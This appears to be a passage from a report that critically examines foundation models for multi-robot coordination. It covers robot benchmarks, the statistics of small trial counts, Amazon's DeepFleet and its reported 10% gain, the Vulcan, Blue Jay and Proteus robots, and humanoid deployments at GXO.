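*World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) gives success rates for four tasks with real robots. Two LeKiwi robots transferred blocks in 88% of attempts and unscrewed caps in 70%. Together with a third robot, an OpenArm, they put starfruit into bags in 76% of attempts and passed blocks along in 81%. The average was 78.8%, compared with 65.0% for π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model and the strongest baseline. A team that fails in about one attempt in five would need constant attention in a factory, and the success rates do not show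 whether the improvement came from better coordination or just better gripping.

In *MAWAM*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score each robot's own part of a task separately from the joint part. Their simulated benchmark includes only tasks that no single robot could do alone. In one task, a robot holds a spring-loaded cabinet door open while another puts a pot inside. If the first robot opens the door properly but lets go too soon, it can still get credit for its own part, but the team loses points for collaboration. A trial counts as a success only if everything works.

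Their model also uses one set of weights for all the robots, but it predicts what all their cameras will show over the next few moments and uses the combined forecast to choose each robot's movements. If the forecast shows the door closing, the model can account for that in both robots' movements. Separate copies of a model, each with only its own robot's camera images, would have to infer from those images what the other robot was about to do.

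In simulation, the model succeeded in 82.7% of trials across seven tasks, 30.7 percentage points more than the strongest baseline. The team also ran it on a real Franka arm working with a robot of a different type. Each robot received a separate instruction describing its role, so the model coordinated the movements but did not divide up the work. The planners in CoPlanVLM and the Stuttgart cell instead assign the tasks and leave the detailed movements to conventional software.

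### What 20 successes in 20 trials prove

Published tests on real machines include few trials. Mandi and colleagues ran 10 trials per set-up with their robot arm and its human partner, and the two TurtleBots did 18 runs in total. With so few trials, even a perfect score is compatible with a wide range of failure rates.

Suppose a pair of robots succeeds in all 20 trials. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

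(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

1 − p = ²⁰√0.05 ≈ 0.861

p ≈ 0.139

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 14%. At that rate, a robot pair doing 600 tasks in a shift would fail about 83 times, yet still have a reasonable chance of a perfect score in the laboratory. The same calculation for larger tests shows that this upper limit falls slowly.

| Trials, all successful | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in a shift of 600 tasks |
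|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 83 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 35 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 18 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.6 |

At two minutes per trial, including resetting the scene, 20 trials take 40 minutes and 3,000 take 100 hours. For a company that wants to install the robots, 100 hours of testing is feasible.

The uncertainty is larger still when some trials fail. The TurtleBots succeeded in 15 of 18 runs, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of 59% to 96% for the true success rate. This range is only approximate because the researchers ran each of nine instructions twice, and both runs of an instruction may fail for the same reason.

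Results from different laboratories are also hard to compare. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out that evaluations of GPT-6 Astra on the same robot benchmark, RoboDojo, differed in the task knowledge available to the model and the number of actions it could take, so a higher score may reflect an easier test.

However many trials are run, the calculation assumes that future tasks will resemble the ones tested. If all 3,000 trials use the same box under the same lamps, they establish a low failure rate only for those conditions. The rate could rise as soon as a packaging supplier switches to shinier tape.

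## Amazon's DeepFleet: tests on warehouse records and a reported 10% gain

DeepFleet is a set of foundation models that predict how all the robots on a warehouse floor will move. Amazon trained it on several million hours of robot driving, out of the billions it has recorded in its warehouses. Amazon announced DeepFleet in mid-2025, along with the delivery of its millionth robot, and said it would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. The company has since published a detailed test of the predictions, but almost nothing to explain the 10% figure.

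### Why Amazon predicts robots whose software it knows

Amazon knows which algorithms its robots run, so it could in principle forecast their movements by running the same algorithms in a simulator. An August 2025 Amazon Science post, *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, gives limited computing time as one reason for training a model instead. The fleet already uses all the available computing time to plan its movements, and simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take far too much computation.

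Suppose a planner has to send 50 robots across the floor by either the north or the south aisle, and needs to predict within seconds which would cause fewer jams over the next minute. A faithful simulation has to plan every robot's route repeatedly, as the real software does, so simulating one minute takes about as much computing as running the floor for one minute, and comparing two aisles takes twice as much. A trained model skips the planning and estimates from past records what each robot will probably do next.

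The other reason is that Amazon sees prediction as pretraining, like next-word prediction for language models. It hopes that a model trained to predict robot positions will learn how traffic works in general, so that engineers can adapt it to choose routes or assign jobs.

Predicting traffic does not by itself improve it. The models learn to copy what robots did under the existing software, including the jams. Any gain has to come from a planner that uses the forecasts to make better choices, or from further training towards a goal such as shorter trips. The *DeepFleet* paper lists congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and proactive rescheduling as possible uses, but tests only the forecasts.

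### The floor as a graph

The paper describes each floor as a directed graph, whose vertices are the places where a robot can be and whose edges are the permitted moves between them. Each vertex is labeled with its purpose, such as travel, charging or pod storage. On storage floors, robots carry pods of goods to workers. On sortation floors, each robot carries one package and uses a small conveyor belt to eject it at the right chute. A central coordinator issues the tasks on both kinds of floor.

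A robot's state at time t consists of its position, its heading, its goal and whether it is carrying something. For example, a robot might be at vertex 212, facing east, on its way to station 4 with a pod. Its next action is to drive forward one or more vertices, turn by 90 or 180 degrees, load or unload, or wait.

If Sₜ is the state of the whole floor at time t and Aₜ is the set of actions that all robots take, the task is to find a function F that continues a recording:

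F(Sₜ₋ₖ, …, Sₜ; Aₜ₋ₖ, …, Aₜ₋₁) = (Âₜ, …, Âₜ₊ₕ₋₁; Ŝₜ₊₁, …, Ŝₜ₊ₕ)

Here k is the number of past steps the model receives, h is the number of steps it forecasts, and the hats mark predictions. The models usually predict one step, take the result as new input and repeat, which researchers call a rollout. The robots' goals are part of the input, so the model forecasts how a robot will get to station 4 but does not assign the robot to that station.

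### Four designs

Amazon Robotics built four versions, which differ mainly in how much of the floor they take into account and how they represent it. The robot-centric model predicts each robot's next action from its immediate surroundings. The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's next action, but uses information about every other robot and every vertex on the floor. The image-floor model treats the floor as a video in which each vertex is a pixel, and predicts the next frame. The graph-floor model represents the floor as a network of vertices and edges, and passes information along the edges between neighbouring vertices.

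The robot-centric model takes in data on the 30 robots, 100 vertices and 100 objects (such as pods, chutes and charging stations) nearest to one robot. All positions are relative to that robot, so a queue ahead is represented the same way whether the robot is facing north or east. The first half of the network condenses this data into a single list of numbers. The second half uses the most recent lists and the robot's recent actions to give a probability for every possible next action.

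During training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the robot's real next action. If the model assigned "forward" a probability of 70% and the robot drove forward, the penalty is 0.36. If the robot waited instead, and the model had assigned waiting a probability of 10%, the penalty is 2.30. Training adjusts the network to make the total penalty over millions of recorded actions as low as possible.

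The model predicts each robot's action separately, so two predicted moves can conflict. To resolve conflicts, an ordinary program goes through the robots one at a time. Each robot reserves the vertices it needs for its move, or waits if another robot has already reserved any of them.

Suppose robots A and B are both about to enter the same crossing, and robot C is right behind B. The program processes A first, so A reserves the crossing and drives on. B has to wait, and so does C, because B is in its way. The program then passes the new state of the floor back to the model for the next prediction. In the image-floor and graph-floor models, a disputed vertex goes to the robot whose predicted move has the higher confidence.

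This rule prevents robots from colliding in the forecast, but it also creates queues. Some of the congestion in a rollout therefore comes from the reservation program rather than the model's predictions, so a model that often predicts moves that would cause collisions could still produce plausible-looking jams.

### The test on seven unfamiliar floors

The test data covered seven days on seven warehouse floors that Amazon had left out of training. In this open-loop test, each model started from recorded situations and predicted the next 60 seconds, and the researchers compared its predictions with what the robots had done.

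Testing on unfamiliar floors is more demanding, because a model can't rely on memorising where jams usually form. It is also relevant to DeepFleet's purpose of serving many warehouses with the same models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues instead used coding agents to adapt a planner to a single floor, giving up some generality for throughput.

Amazon measured the error in predicted positions with dynamic time warping, which compares two paths after stretching or compressing time to match them as closely as possible. Suppose a robot is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 metres along an aisle in five successive seconds, and the model predicted 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres. The prediction is off by an average of 0.6 metres when compared second by second. Dynamic time warping gives an error of zero, because the predicted path is right and only its timing is a second late. Errors in this measure therefore come mostly from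 wrong turns or wrong distances.

The second measure concerns delays that robots cause one another. It starts from the share of travel time lost to other robots:

delay share = (actual travel time − free-flow travel time) / actual travel time

The free-flow time is how long the same trips would take if robots could pass through each other. If a group of robots needs 100 minutes for trips with a free-flow time of 80 minutes, the delay share is 20%. The congestion delay error is the relative difference between the predicted and actual shares. In this example, an error of 3.4% would mean that the model predicted a share of about 19.3% or 20.7%.

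| Design | Parameters | Training data, robot-hours | Position error, metres | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.68 | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.11 | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.02 | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.75 | 14.22% |

The robot-centric model did best on both measures. The graph-floor model came second on position with only 13 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the Llama 3 model that controlled simulated traffic lights. The image-floor model failed, with an error of 187% on delay share, which could mean a forecast of 57% when the true share was 20%. Its predicted robots also made large jumps from one second to the next.

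An average position error of 8.68 metres is large for a robot that carries shelves about a metre wide, since the predicted position can easily be in the wrong aisle. The forecast of total delay can still be accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the model predicts that robot A will take aisle 3 and robot B will take aisle 4, and they actually do the reverse, both positions are wrong but both aisles are as full as predicted. However, the delay measure does not show whether the model predicted jams in the right places, and routing robots around a jam requires its location.

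Amazon also measured how well the models predicted when robots would load and unload. The robot-floor model was clearly the best, with an error of 6.53, compared with 14.91 for the robot-centric model. The paper gives no unit, but its definition of the error implies seconds. An error of about 15 seconds would be large in a 60-second forecast.

These results are only a rough guide to which design is best. Amazon Robotics chose the model sizes to fit its hardware and concedes that the differences make direct comparison difficult. The robot-floor model had nearly nine times as many parameters as the robot-centric model but a seventh of the training data, so it might match it with more data. The evidence against the image-floor model is stronger, because that model did far worse than the graph-floor model despite having more training data.

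### What the test leaves open

The paper compares the four designs only with each other. A useful baseline would be to predict that the delay share over the next minute will be the same as over the last. Jams often last longer than a minute, so this forecast could be quite good, and it requires no training. Without such a comparison, an error of 3.4% is hard to judge. The paper also gives a single average for each measure, so readers cannot tell whether the model did equally well on all seven floors or failed on one.

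Speed is the main argument for a trained model, but the paper gives a running time only for the image-floor model, which takes about 20 milliseconds per step on a floor of 256 by 256 cells. If each step covers one second, the model could forecast a minute of activity in 1.2 seconds. According to Amazon Science, the company is continuing with the other three designs, but it gives no running times for them. The robot-centric model is much smaller than the image-floor model, but it must make a prediction for every robot on the floor.

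A 60-second forecast is also too short to show whether a new planning method would help a warehouse ship more orders, though it may be enough to steer a robot around a jam that is about to form. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations*, a later Amazon study by Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues (2026), examined pods that are buried behind other pods. In its simulator, a change in how robots dig out these pods took about four minutes to affect throughput.

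The most important limit is that the models learned from robots that did not act on the models' forecasts. Suppose a model predicts a jam in aisle 3, and the planner sends ten robots through aisle 4 instead. The training records contain little such behaviour, so the next forecast may be less accurate. If many robots avoid aisle 3 at once, the jam may also move to aisle 4. Only a closed-loop test can show whether these problems occur, and the paper does not include one, either in a simulator or on a real warehouse floor.

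### How far larger models would help

Amazon Robotics also tested whether more data and larger models would improve the two most promising designs, robot-centric and graph-floor. With a fixed amount of computing, a larger model can learn more complex patterns but trains on less data. The researchers therefore trained models of several sizes with the same amount of computing, looked for the size with the lowest training penalty, and repeated this with more computing.

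The best size for the graph-floor model grew predictably as computing increased by a factor of 100. Extending this trend, the researchers estimate that the best model to train with 10²² calculations would have about 1 billion parameters and use 6.6 million recorded episodes of floor activity. It would be about 80 times as large as the model in the table and take a few weeks to train on a small cluster of chips. The robot-centric model also improved with size, but its training runs were too short to establish a trend.

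Amazon is in a good position to continue this work because it has much more data. It trained the robot-centric model on 5 million robot-hours, less than 1% of the billions it has on record. But the scaling experiments measured how well the models predict recorded movements, and a lower training loss does not necessarily mean fewer jams in a warehouse.

### The reported 10%

The 10% figure comes from company statements, which first presented it as a forecast and later as a result. Amazon's announcement mostly used the future tense, saying that DeepFleet "will improve" the fleet's travel efficiency by 10% and will coordinate robots across a network of more than 300 facilities. On 3 July 2025, the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported the figure as an estimate of what the technology should achieve. In its quarterly results of 31 July, Amazon (2025) listed the 10% among its recent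 highlights. On the earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that DeepFleet had improved travel efficiency by 10%, as Digital Commerce 360 reported.

The August post by Amazon Science is less clear about what DeepFleet already does. Near the beginning, it says that DeepFleet "can already help assign tasks" and route robots around potential congestion, and that this makes robot deployments 10% more efficient. But at the end, it describes predicting congestion as the initial use and assigning robots to tasks as a longer-term goal. The research paper describes the applications in Amazon's warehouses as work in progress and does not mention the 10% gain.

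One possible explanation is that an early version was running at some sites while the researchers were still working on the models in the paper. Another is that the 10% was a projection that was later reported as a result. The published material does not show which is right.

The statements also use different measures. Robots that need 10% less time for the same trips can make 11% more trips in the same travel time, while a 10% increase in trips means each trip takes 9% less time. This difference is small, but "the efficiency of robot deployments" could also include time spent waiting at stations or the number of robots a site needs.

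### What Amazon has not disclosed

None of these statements includes the baseline for the 10% gain. Amazon could have isolated the model's effect by comparing the same planning software with and without DeepFleet's forecasts. But if it compared new software with an older version that differed in several ways, other improvements might account for part of the gain.

Amazon has not published how many sites it measured or for how long, either. Congestion depends on order volume, so robots will travel faster in a quiet month than during a sales event, whatever software they use. The company also does not report how the gain varied between sites. An average of 10% could mean 10% everywhere, or 30% at a third of the sites and nothing at the rest.

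It is also unclear how many robots DeepFleet directs. The results release of 31 July describes it as making more than a million robots work smarter, while the research paper refers to data from hundreds of thousands. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy writes that the million robots help with stowing, picking, sorting and transport within buildings. A robot arm that picks items from a shelf has no travel time to save, so DeepFleet does not direct all of the million.

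Outsiders can at least work out what a 10% gain would require. Suppose an average trip takes 100 seconds, of which a robot loses 20 to delays caused by other robots. If DeepFleet only reduces congestion and leaves trips otherwise unchanged, it has to halve that delay to cut travel time by 10%. If robots lose 8 seconds per trip, eliminating the delay entirely would save only 8%, and the rest would have to come from shorter routes, for example by assigning jobs to closer robots. Amazon tested the models on the share of travel time lost to these delays on its floors, but has not published those figures.

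Amazon has hundreds of warehouses, so it could easily run a convincing test. It could switch the forecasts on and off on randomly chosen days at a few dozen sites and compare travel times and finished orders. It may well have done this internally.

### From travel time to finished orders

Even if DeepFleet does cut robots' travel time by 10%, the number of orders a warehouse completes will rise by less than 10%, because driving is only part of a robot's cycle. Suppose a robot's cycle takes 100 seconds, with 60 spent driving and 40 spent lifting the pod, queuing and waiting at the station while a worker takes out an item. Cutting travel time by 10% shortens the cycle to 94 seconds, so the robot completes 38.3 cycles an hour instead of 36, a gain of about 6%. If driving took up only 40% of the cycle, the gain would be about 4%.

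The workstations can cancel this gain. With 100 such robots, the floor delivers 3,600 pods an hour before the improvement and could deliver 3,830 after it. If the workers at the stations can handle only 3,600, the robots will arrive earlier and spend the 6 seconds they saved in the queue. The warehouse could still save equipment and energy by doing the same work with 94 robots, but customers would not get their parcels any sooner.

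Tokekar and colleagues simulated an example of this bottleneck. Half of the picking stations on a floor with 1,600 robots closed partway through an eight-hour run, as might happen at a shift change. Throughput dropped sharply, although the number of robots stayed the same. Allowing longer queues at the remaining stations recovered part of the loss, because workers then rarely had to wait for the next pod.

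### No published test since

As of December 2026, Amazon does not appear to have published a test of the reported 10% gain. The robotics passage of Jassy's 2026 letter does not mention DeepFleet. The study by Tokekar and colleagues does not test the 10% gain, but it shows how Amazon's researchers report a gain when they publish the details.

Their method uses no foundation model. It slowly raises and lowers two settings of the planning software, measures whether throughput rises and falls with them, and then moves each setting in the direction that increases throughput. One setting controls whether robots send obstructing pods to another part of the floor or shuffle them around on the spot, and the other sets how much work may queue at each station.

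The baseline was a fixed pair of settings that the researchers had tuned for 300 robots on one floor. They then changed the number of robots, the layout or both. Over 25 simulated runs, the automatic method raised throughput by an average of 5.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 7.4%. Individual runs ranged from a 3.0% loss to a 17.3% gain. When both the layout and the number of robots changed, the confidence interval included zero. In five further runs in which stations closed, throughput rose by an average of 8.4%.

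These gains come from a simulator, and the researchers warn that settings which work there may not work on real warehouse floors. But they do report the baseline, the number of runs and how much the results varied. If the benefit of adjusting two settings depends this much on the floor and the number of robots, DeepFleet's company-wide average is a poor guide to the gain at any one warehouse.

### The three questions

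DeepFleet fits the definition of a foundation model reasonably well, although it is not a language model. Amazon trained it on broad data from many warehouses and intends to adapt it to several tasks. The paper covers only the training, not the adaptation that would turn traffic forecasts into a tool for coordination.

According to the company post, the model already helps assign and route robots, and so affects what they do. The research paper, however, describes only forecasts made from recordings, and Amazon has not explained how its planning software uses those forecasts.

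DeepFleet involves more than one embodied agent and is the clearest case of a foundation model built for a whole fleet. It predicts congestion, which would not occur with only one robot on the floor.

In the published design, a central program assigns the tasks, and DeepFleet predicts how the robots will move while they carry them out. If the planner uses these forecasts to choose routes, the model helps with coordination roughly as a traffic report helps a dispatcher. It would coordinate the robots itself only if it also chose their tasks or routes. In August 2025, Amazon still described having the model assign tasks as a longer-term goal.

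## Company reports from warehouses

Most of Amazon's million robots only carry things. The company's robotics chief, Scott Dresser, said in an October 2026 interview that a few thousand are arms that pick up goods or parcels, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. BTW Media also warns, in *Amazon robotics at one million machines*, that the total combines machines with very different jobs, such as following a grid across the floor and reaching into crowded shelves. DeepFleet covers the robots that drive. Amazon has made separate claims about its arms and about robots that take instructions in ordinary language, and other companies have made similar claims about humanoids.

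### Blue Jay

In October 2025, Amazon presented Blue Jay, a group of robot arms that pick, store and consolidate items in one workspace instead of three separate stations. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), an article on Amazon's own news site, reports that Amazon was testing it in production at a site in South Carolina, where it could handle about 75% of the types of items that Amazon stores. Amazon developed it in just over a year, compared with three or more years for earlier arms.

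The 75% is a share of item types, so it doesn't measure how often the arms dropped something. Greenawalt promised more efficiency in less space but gave no figures for throughput or cost.

Amazon shelved Blue Jay in January 2026 and reassigned its team, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Unnamed people blamed the cost, complicated manufacturing and implementation problems. Jacobs, in *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut*, adds that Blue Jay was tied to a fixed warehouse layout and that Amazon is moving to a modular design called Orbital. In February, Amazon added a note to its launch page saying that it no longer uses Blue Jay in operations but will keep using the underlying technology. A spokesperson called Blue Jay a prototype. TechBriefly's *Amazon shuts down Blue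 Jay warehouse robotics project after six months* (2026) points out that the launch material had not made this clear.

None of these reasons concerns how well the arms handled items, so Blue Jay may have done everything Amazon claimed and still cost more than the three stations it was meant to replace.

Greenawalt credits AI mainly with speeding up Blue Jay's development, because engineers could try dozens of prototypes in a physics simulation. This does not show that a foundation model made decisions when it was operating. Blue Jay had several arms, but Greenawalt does not explain what software coordinated them.

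### Storing items with Vulcan

Amazon has published much better data on Vulcan, a pair of robots with a sense of touch. Vulcan Stow puts items into the compartments of fabric pods, and Vulcan Pick takes them out. Elastic bands across each compartment keep the contents from falling out. Workers need a stepladder to reach the top row. Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions* describes a plan for the robots to do most of the work on the highest and lowest shelves, while people handle the middle shelves and the difficult items.

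The pilot used six Vulcan Stow robots in Spokane, Washington, and Amazon planned to add 30 there. Hogg (2025) reported in May that Amazon was testing Vulcan for picking in Hamburg and planned further rollouts in the United States and Germany in 2026. Dresser now expects wider use in 2027.

At a Vulcan Stow station, a person checks each item and puts it on a conveyor. Each robot keeps up to 32 items in a rack. When a pod arrives, cameras scan it and a program chooses which item to put in which compartment. One arm pulls the elastic bands aside. Another pushes the contents over with a thin metal plank and ejects the new item from a gripper with built-in conveyor belts. If there is still too little room, the robot returns the item to the rack.

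Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, had human observers check 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.86% |
| Item not stored, but still held by the robot | 9.31% |
| An item fell to the floor | 3.77% |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% |
| An item was damaged | 0.24% |

The robots succeeded in 91% of attempts when there was already enough space and 67% when they had to push things aside. In March 2025, they stored an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor and a design target of 300.

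One person feeds three robots, so the labour saving could be larger than these speeds suggest. Three robots store 672 items an hour, but this takes about 783 attempts, and 4.83% of them, or 38 an hour, end in a defect that someone has to fix. If each defect takes one minute to fix, the robots store about 412 items per hour of human work, compared with 243 for people working by hand. At three minutes each, the figure drops to about 232. This calculation is somewhat biased against the robots because it counts their errors but not people's, which the comparison by Hudson and colleagues doesn't cover. It also leaves out the time people spend clearing jams and restarting equipment.

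Hudson and colleagues conclude that further expansion requires a "disproportionate focus on reducing defects". They also estimate that robots working only on the top rows would make the human workers 4.5% faster, because people would no longer have to climb stepladders. This benefit does not require the robots to be as fast as people.

Amazon also compared two ways of choosing the next item and compartment. The older method gives priority to the type of movement that has succeeded most often. The newer one uses decision trees, a long-established kind of machine learning, to estimate the chance of success and the time needed for each combination. The researchers randomly assigned arriving pods to one method or the other. The older method averaged 308 items an hour over 695 pods, and the newer one averaged 326 items an hour over 227 pods, a gain of 6%.

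### Picking, and handing over to people

Vulcan Pick has a harder task because it must pick the particular item a customer ordered and can't choose an easier one. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a six-month deployment in which the robot processed more than 12,000 customer orders, with a success rate of over 90%.

Before a pod moves, a program uses existing photographs of each compartment to check whether the picking robot can recognise and reach the item. If the robot can't, the order goes to a person. Otherwise, a mobile robot brings the pod to the picking station, where one arm holds the bands open and another pulls the item out with a suction tool. A camera takes ten pictures a second to check whether other items have shifted. If the first grip fails, the picking robot tries another spot, and after too many failures it leaves the item to a person.

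Huxiu gives the paper's figures for January to March 2025, which cover only orders that had passed the first check.

| Stage | Orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the robot | 6,561 | 100% |
| Robot tried to pull the item out | 5,157 | 78.6% |
| Robot succeeded | 4,690 | 71.5% |

The success rate of over 90% therefore covers only the orders in which the robot tried to pull the item out (4,690 of 5,157). For a warehouse manager, 71.5% is more useful, because the other orders also took up robot and pod time. Park and colleagues designed the system for up to 80% of customer requests. If 80% of orders passed the first check and 71.5% of those succeeded, the robot would complete 57% of all orders.

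About 19.4% of the assigned orders went to people because the robot arm could not deal with the bands or find a safe way to pick the item. A mobile robot then has to take the pod to a second station. The researchers note that these extra trips may add to congestion, so an unreliable arm can slow down the fleet of driving robots. They want to improve the first check so that fewer unsuitable orders reach the arm.

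The volume was also low, at about 66 orders a day (12,000 in six months). A human picker working at the rate Kiva's engineers reported in 2008 would handle that many in about seven minutes. The comparison is weak evidence of the robot's top speed, because the trial was meant to test whether the robot could work with the warehouse's software and real orders. But at that volume, the trial was far from ordinary production.

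Each picking cell in Amazon's Vulcan system has five robot arms, including one that sorts the items into boxes. The arms work in a fixed sequence, and the neural networks that Amazon Science describes are trained for particular tasks such as recognising products. Vulcan is an example of several machines cooperating in a real warehouse without a foundation model to coordinate them.

### A small gain measured over a million picks

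Robin, an older Amazon robot arm, lifts parcels off a conveyor with suction cups. Engineers first programmed rules for choosing the next parcel, such as taking the largest or the highest. They later trained a model on past attempts to predict which grip would work. Huxiu reports that in a production test published in 2023, the best rule succeeded in 92.28% of attempts and the trained model in 93.73%.

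The trained model failed 19% less often, an improvement of 1.45 percentage points. A laboratory test with 20 trials could not detect a difference this small, but Amazon made about 1.16 million attempts with each method, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Robin had handled more than 2 billion parcels by then, and over 2 billion attempts the same improvement would prevent about 29 million failures. *Learning to optimize package picking for large scale real world robot induction* (2025) also relies on production tests, with 2 million picks.

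These tests show that a large warehouse operator can measure even small gains precisely, counting failures and using an existing method as the baseline. However, they do not involve a foundation model or coordination between arms.

### Project Eluna and the new Proteus

Project Eluna, which Amazon presented together with Blue Jay, advises warehouse floor managers. It combines past and current data from the building to predict bottlenecks. A manager can ask it where to move people to avoid a bottleneck, and it gives a recommendation. Amazon planned a pilot at a Tennessee warehouse for the 2025 holiday season, starting with parcel sorting.

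Eluna comes closer to coordination than Vulcan does, because moving workers between stations affects the whole floor. But the manager decides whether to follow Eluna's advice, and the example concerns people, not robots. A good test would record how often managers accept the recommendations and whether the predicted bottlenecks still occur. The second result would be hard to interpret, because a bottleneck that never appears might have been a false alarm.

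Amazon's Proteus is a low-profile mobile robot that moves carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms. The current version works only in the loading areas of 25 American sites, according to Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). In June 2026, Amazon presented a new version that can move across the whole warehouse floor and take instructions in plain language (Reuters, 2026; Dent, *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*, 2026). Amazon plans to introduce the new version in Europe in the first half of 2027.

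Dresser told Reuters that a worker tells the robot what needs doing, and the robot "figures out the priority, the route, the timing." The language model is coordinating robots if it sets priorities for several of them, but it is only a more convenient interface if it just interprets the worker's request and conventional fleet software decides the rest.

For example, suppose two workers each ask a different Proteus robot to bring an urgent cart to the same loading door. Each robot can interpret its own request correctly and still block the other. A person or system with access to both requests has to decide which cart goes first. Dresser's description doesn't make clear whether a foundation model would make that decision, and a demonstration with a single robot could not show it.

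### FAR-1 and other models for robot arms

Amazon's newest robot model, FAR-1, dates from December 2026 and has 62 billion parameters, about 640 times as many as the best-performing DeepFleet model. It reportedly runs about 500 production robots, which would make it one of the larger uses of a foundation model in physical work. Amazon has not published its task success rates.

Without a success rate, the number of robots says little about reliability, since even rare failures add up across a fleet of 500.

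The number of robots also does not show that the model coordinates them. As with the two Figure humanoids, robots that share a model do not necessarily share a plan. FAR-1 would be an answer to the third question only if its decisions for one robot took account of what the others were doing.

In 2024, Amazon licensed the robot foundation models of Covariant, a Californian company, and hired about a quarter of its staff. Dresser said in October 2026 that Amazon now uses foundation models to help Sparrow, a robotic arm that handles individual products, cope with their variety. Sparrow consolidates leftover stock so that full containers go back into storage.

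Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, announced a foundation model, PRIME-1, in January 2025 and called it the first in commercial warehouse operations. The company trained it on 20 million images from more than 150,000 hours of robot work. It is meant to improve 3D vision, parcel picking and quality control, all of which are single-robot skills.

The table gives the answers to the three questions for the Amazon systems described here.

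| System | Foundation model in the loop? | More than one machine? | Does the model coordinate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Jay | Unclear | Yes, several arms | Unclear |
| Project Eluna | Apparently, as an adviser | It advises on a whole building | Only if a manager follows its advice |
| Vulcan | No | Yes, several arms per station | No |
| New Proteus | Probably, for instructions | Planned as a fleet | Unclear |
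| FAR-1 | Yes | About 500 robots | Not shown |

### Digit's 100,000 totes

GXO runs warehouses for other firms and uses Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics. In Digit's best-known result, the robots moved a total of 100,000 totes (plastic boxes for goods) at GXO. Converting this total into a speed requires the number of robots and the hours they worked. The table assumes the work took one year, with 250 working days and eight-hour shifts.

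| Robots | Shifts a day | Robot-hours | Totes per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 4,000 | 25 |
| 2 | 2 | 8,000 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 |

Assuming a person moves one tote every 30 seconds, they would move 120 an hour, more than twice the highest figure in the table. The robots may have spent much of their time waiting for totes, so their top speed could be much higher than the table shows, but customers pay for that waiting time too.

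The total shows that Digit can do this job many times in a real warehouse. That many repetitions would be enough to measure reliability precisely, but the total counts only successes. It doesn't show how often the robot failed or whether a person stood beside it all day.

Company reports can easily leave out such help. When Fortune (2024) sent a reporter to an Amazon warehouse near Nashville, the tour started late because staff were repairing a robotic system that had gone down. The reporter also saw a worker use a joystick to move a stuck robot. One visit can't show how common such interventions are, but each one takes working time that a total of parcels or totes does not include.

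Companies' choice of words also makes it harder to tell from public statements how much human work a system replaces, which is a large part of its economic benefit. GeekWire's *Amazon meets the media* reports that The New York Times found internal Amazon documents advising staff to avoid the terms "automation" and "A.I." and say "advanced technology" instead. At a robotics event, Amazon's chief technologist for robotics, Tye Brady, presented the new machines as tools that support workers.

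### Keeping walking robots away from people

A robot arm bolted to the floor can be made safe by cutting power to its motors, because brakes then hold it in place. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If a sensor cuts the power when someone comes too close, the robot may fall on that person.

The usual solution is to keep people and walking robots apart. Fences, light barriers or laser scanners mark off an area for the robots, and conveyors or wheeled robots carry goods across the boundary. Before a person enters, the robots have to stop in a stable position. In 2025, ISO, the international standards body, was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance. Until such a standard is in force, manufacturers and warehouse operators have to work out what is safe enough for each site.

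Separation also increases the working time lost to each intervention. Suppose five humanoids share an area and one drops a tote where no robot can reach it. If all five have to stop while a person spends four minutes retrieving it, they lose 20 robot-minutes. With two such incidents an hour, the robots would lose 13% of their working time, even though each dropped a tote only once every two and a half hours on average.

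Brady doubts that warehouses need humanoids. He called them "technology for technology's sake" in an interview with AFP (Barfield, 2025, *Amazon robotics lead casts doubt on eye-catching humanoids*). He argues that engineers should start from the problem and choose a shape for the robot that suits it. Amazon has invested heavily in other kinds of robots, but his argument is reasonable for warehouses, where floors are flat and wheels are simpler than legs. Legs are more useful at sites that were built for people and that their owners can't afford to rebuild.

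### Up to 1,000 humanoids at GXO

In November 2026, GXO and the humanoid maker Apptronik announced a plan to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the companies will expand their trials in working warehouses from 2027. The trials will cover picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes, and must meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations before the rollout goes ahead. The first deployment would follow in North America in late 2027.

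The plan is therefore conditional, and 1,000 is its upper limit. The two companies have worked together since 2024, but the trials still have to show that the robots meet safety and technical requirements and can work alongside GXO's staff and existing automation.

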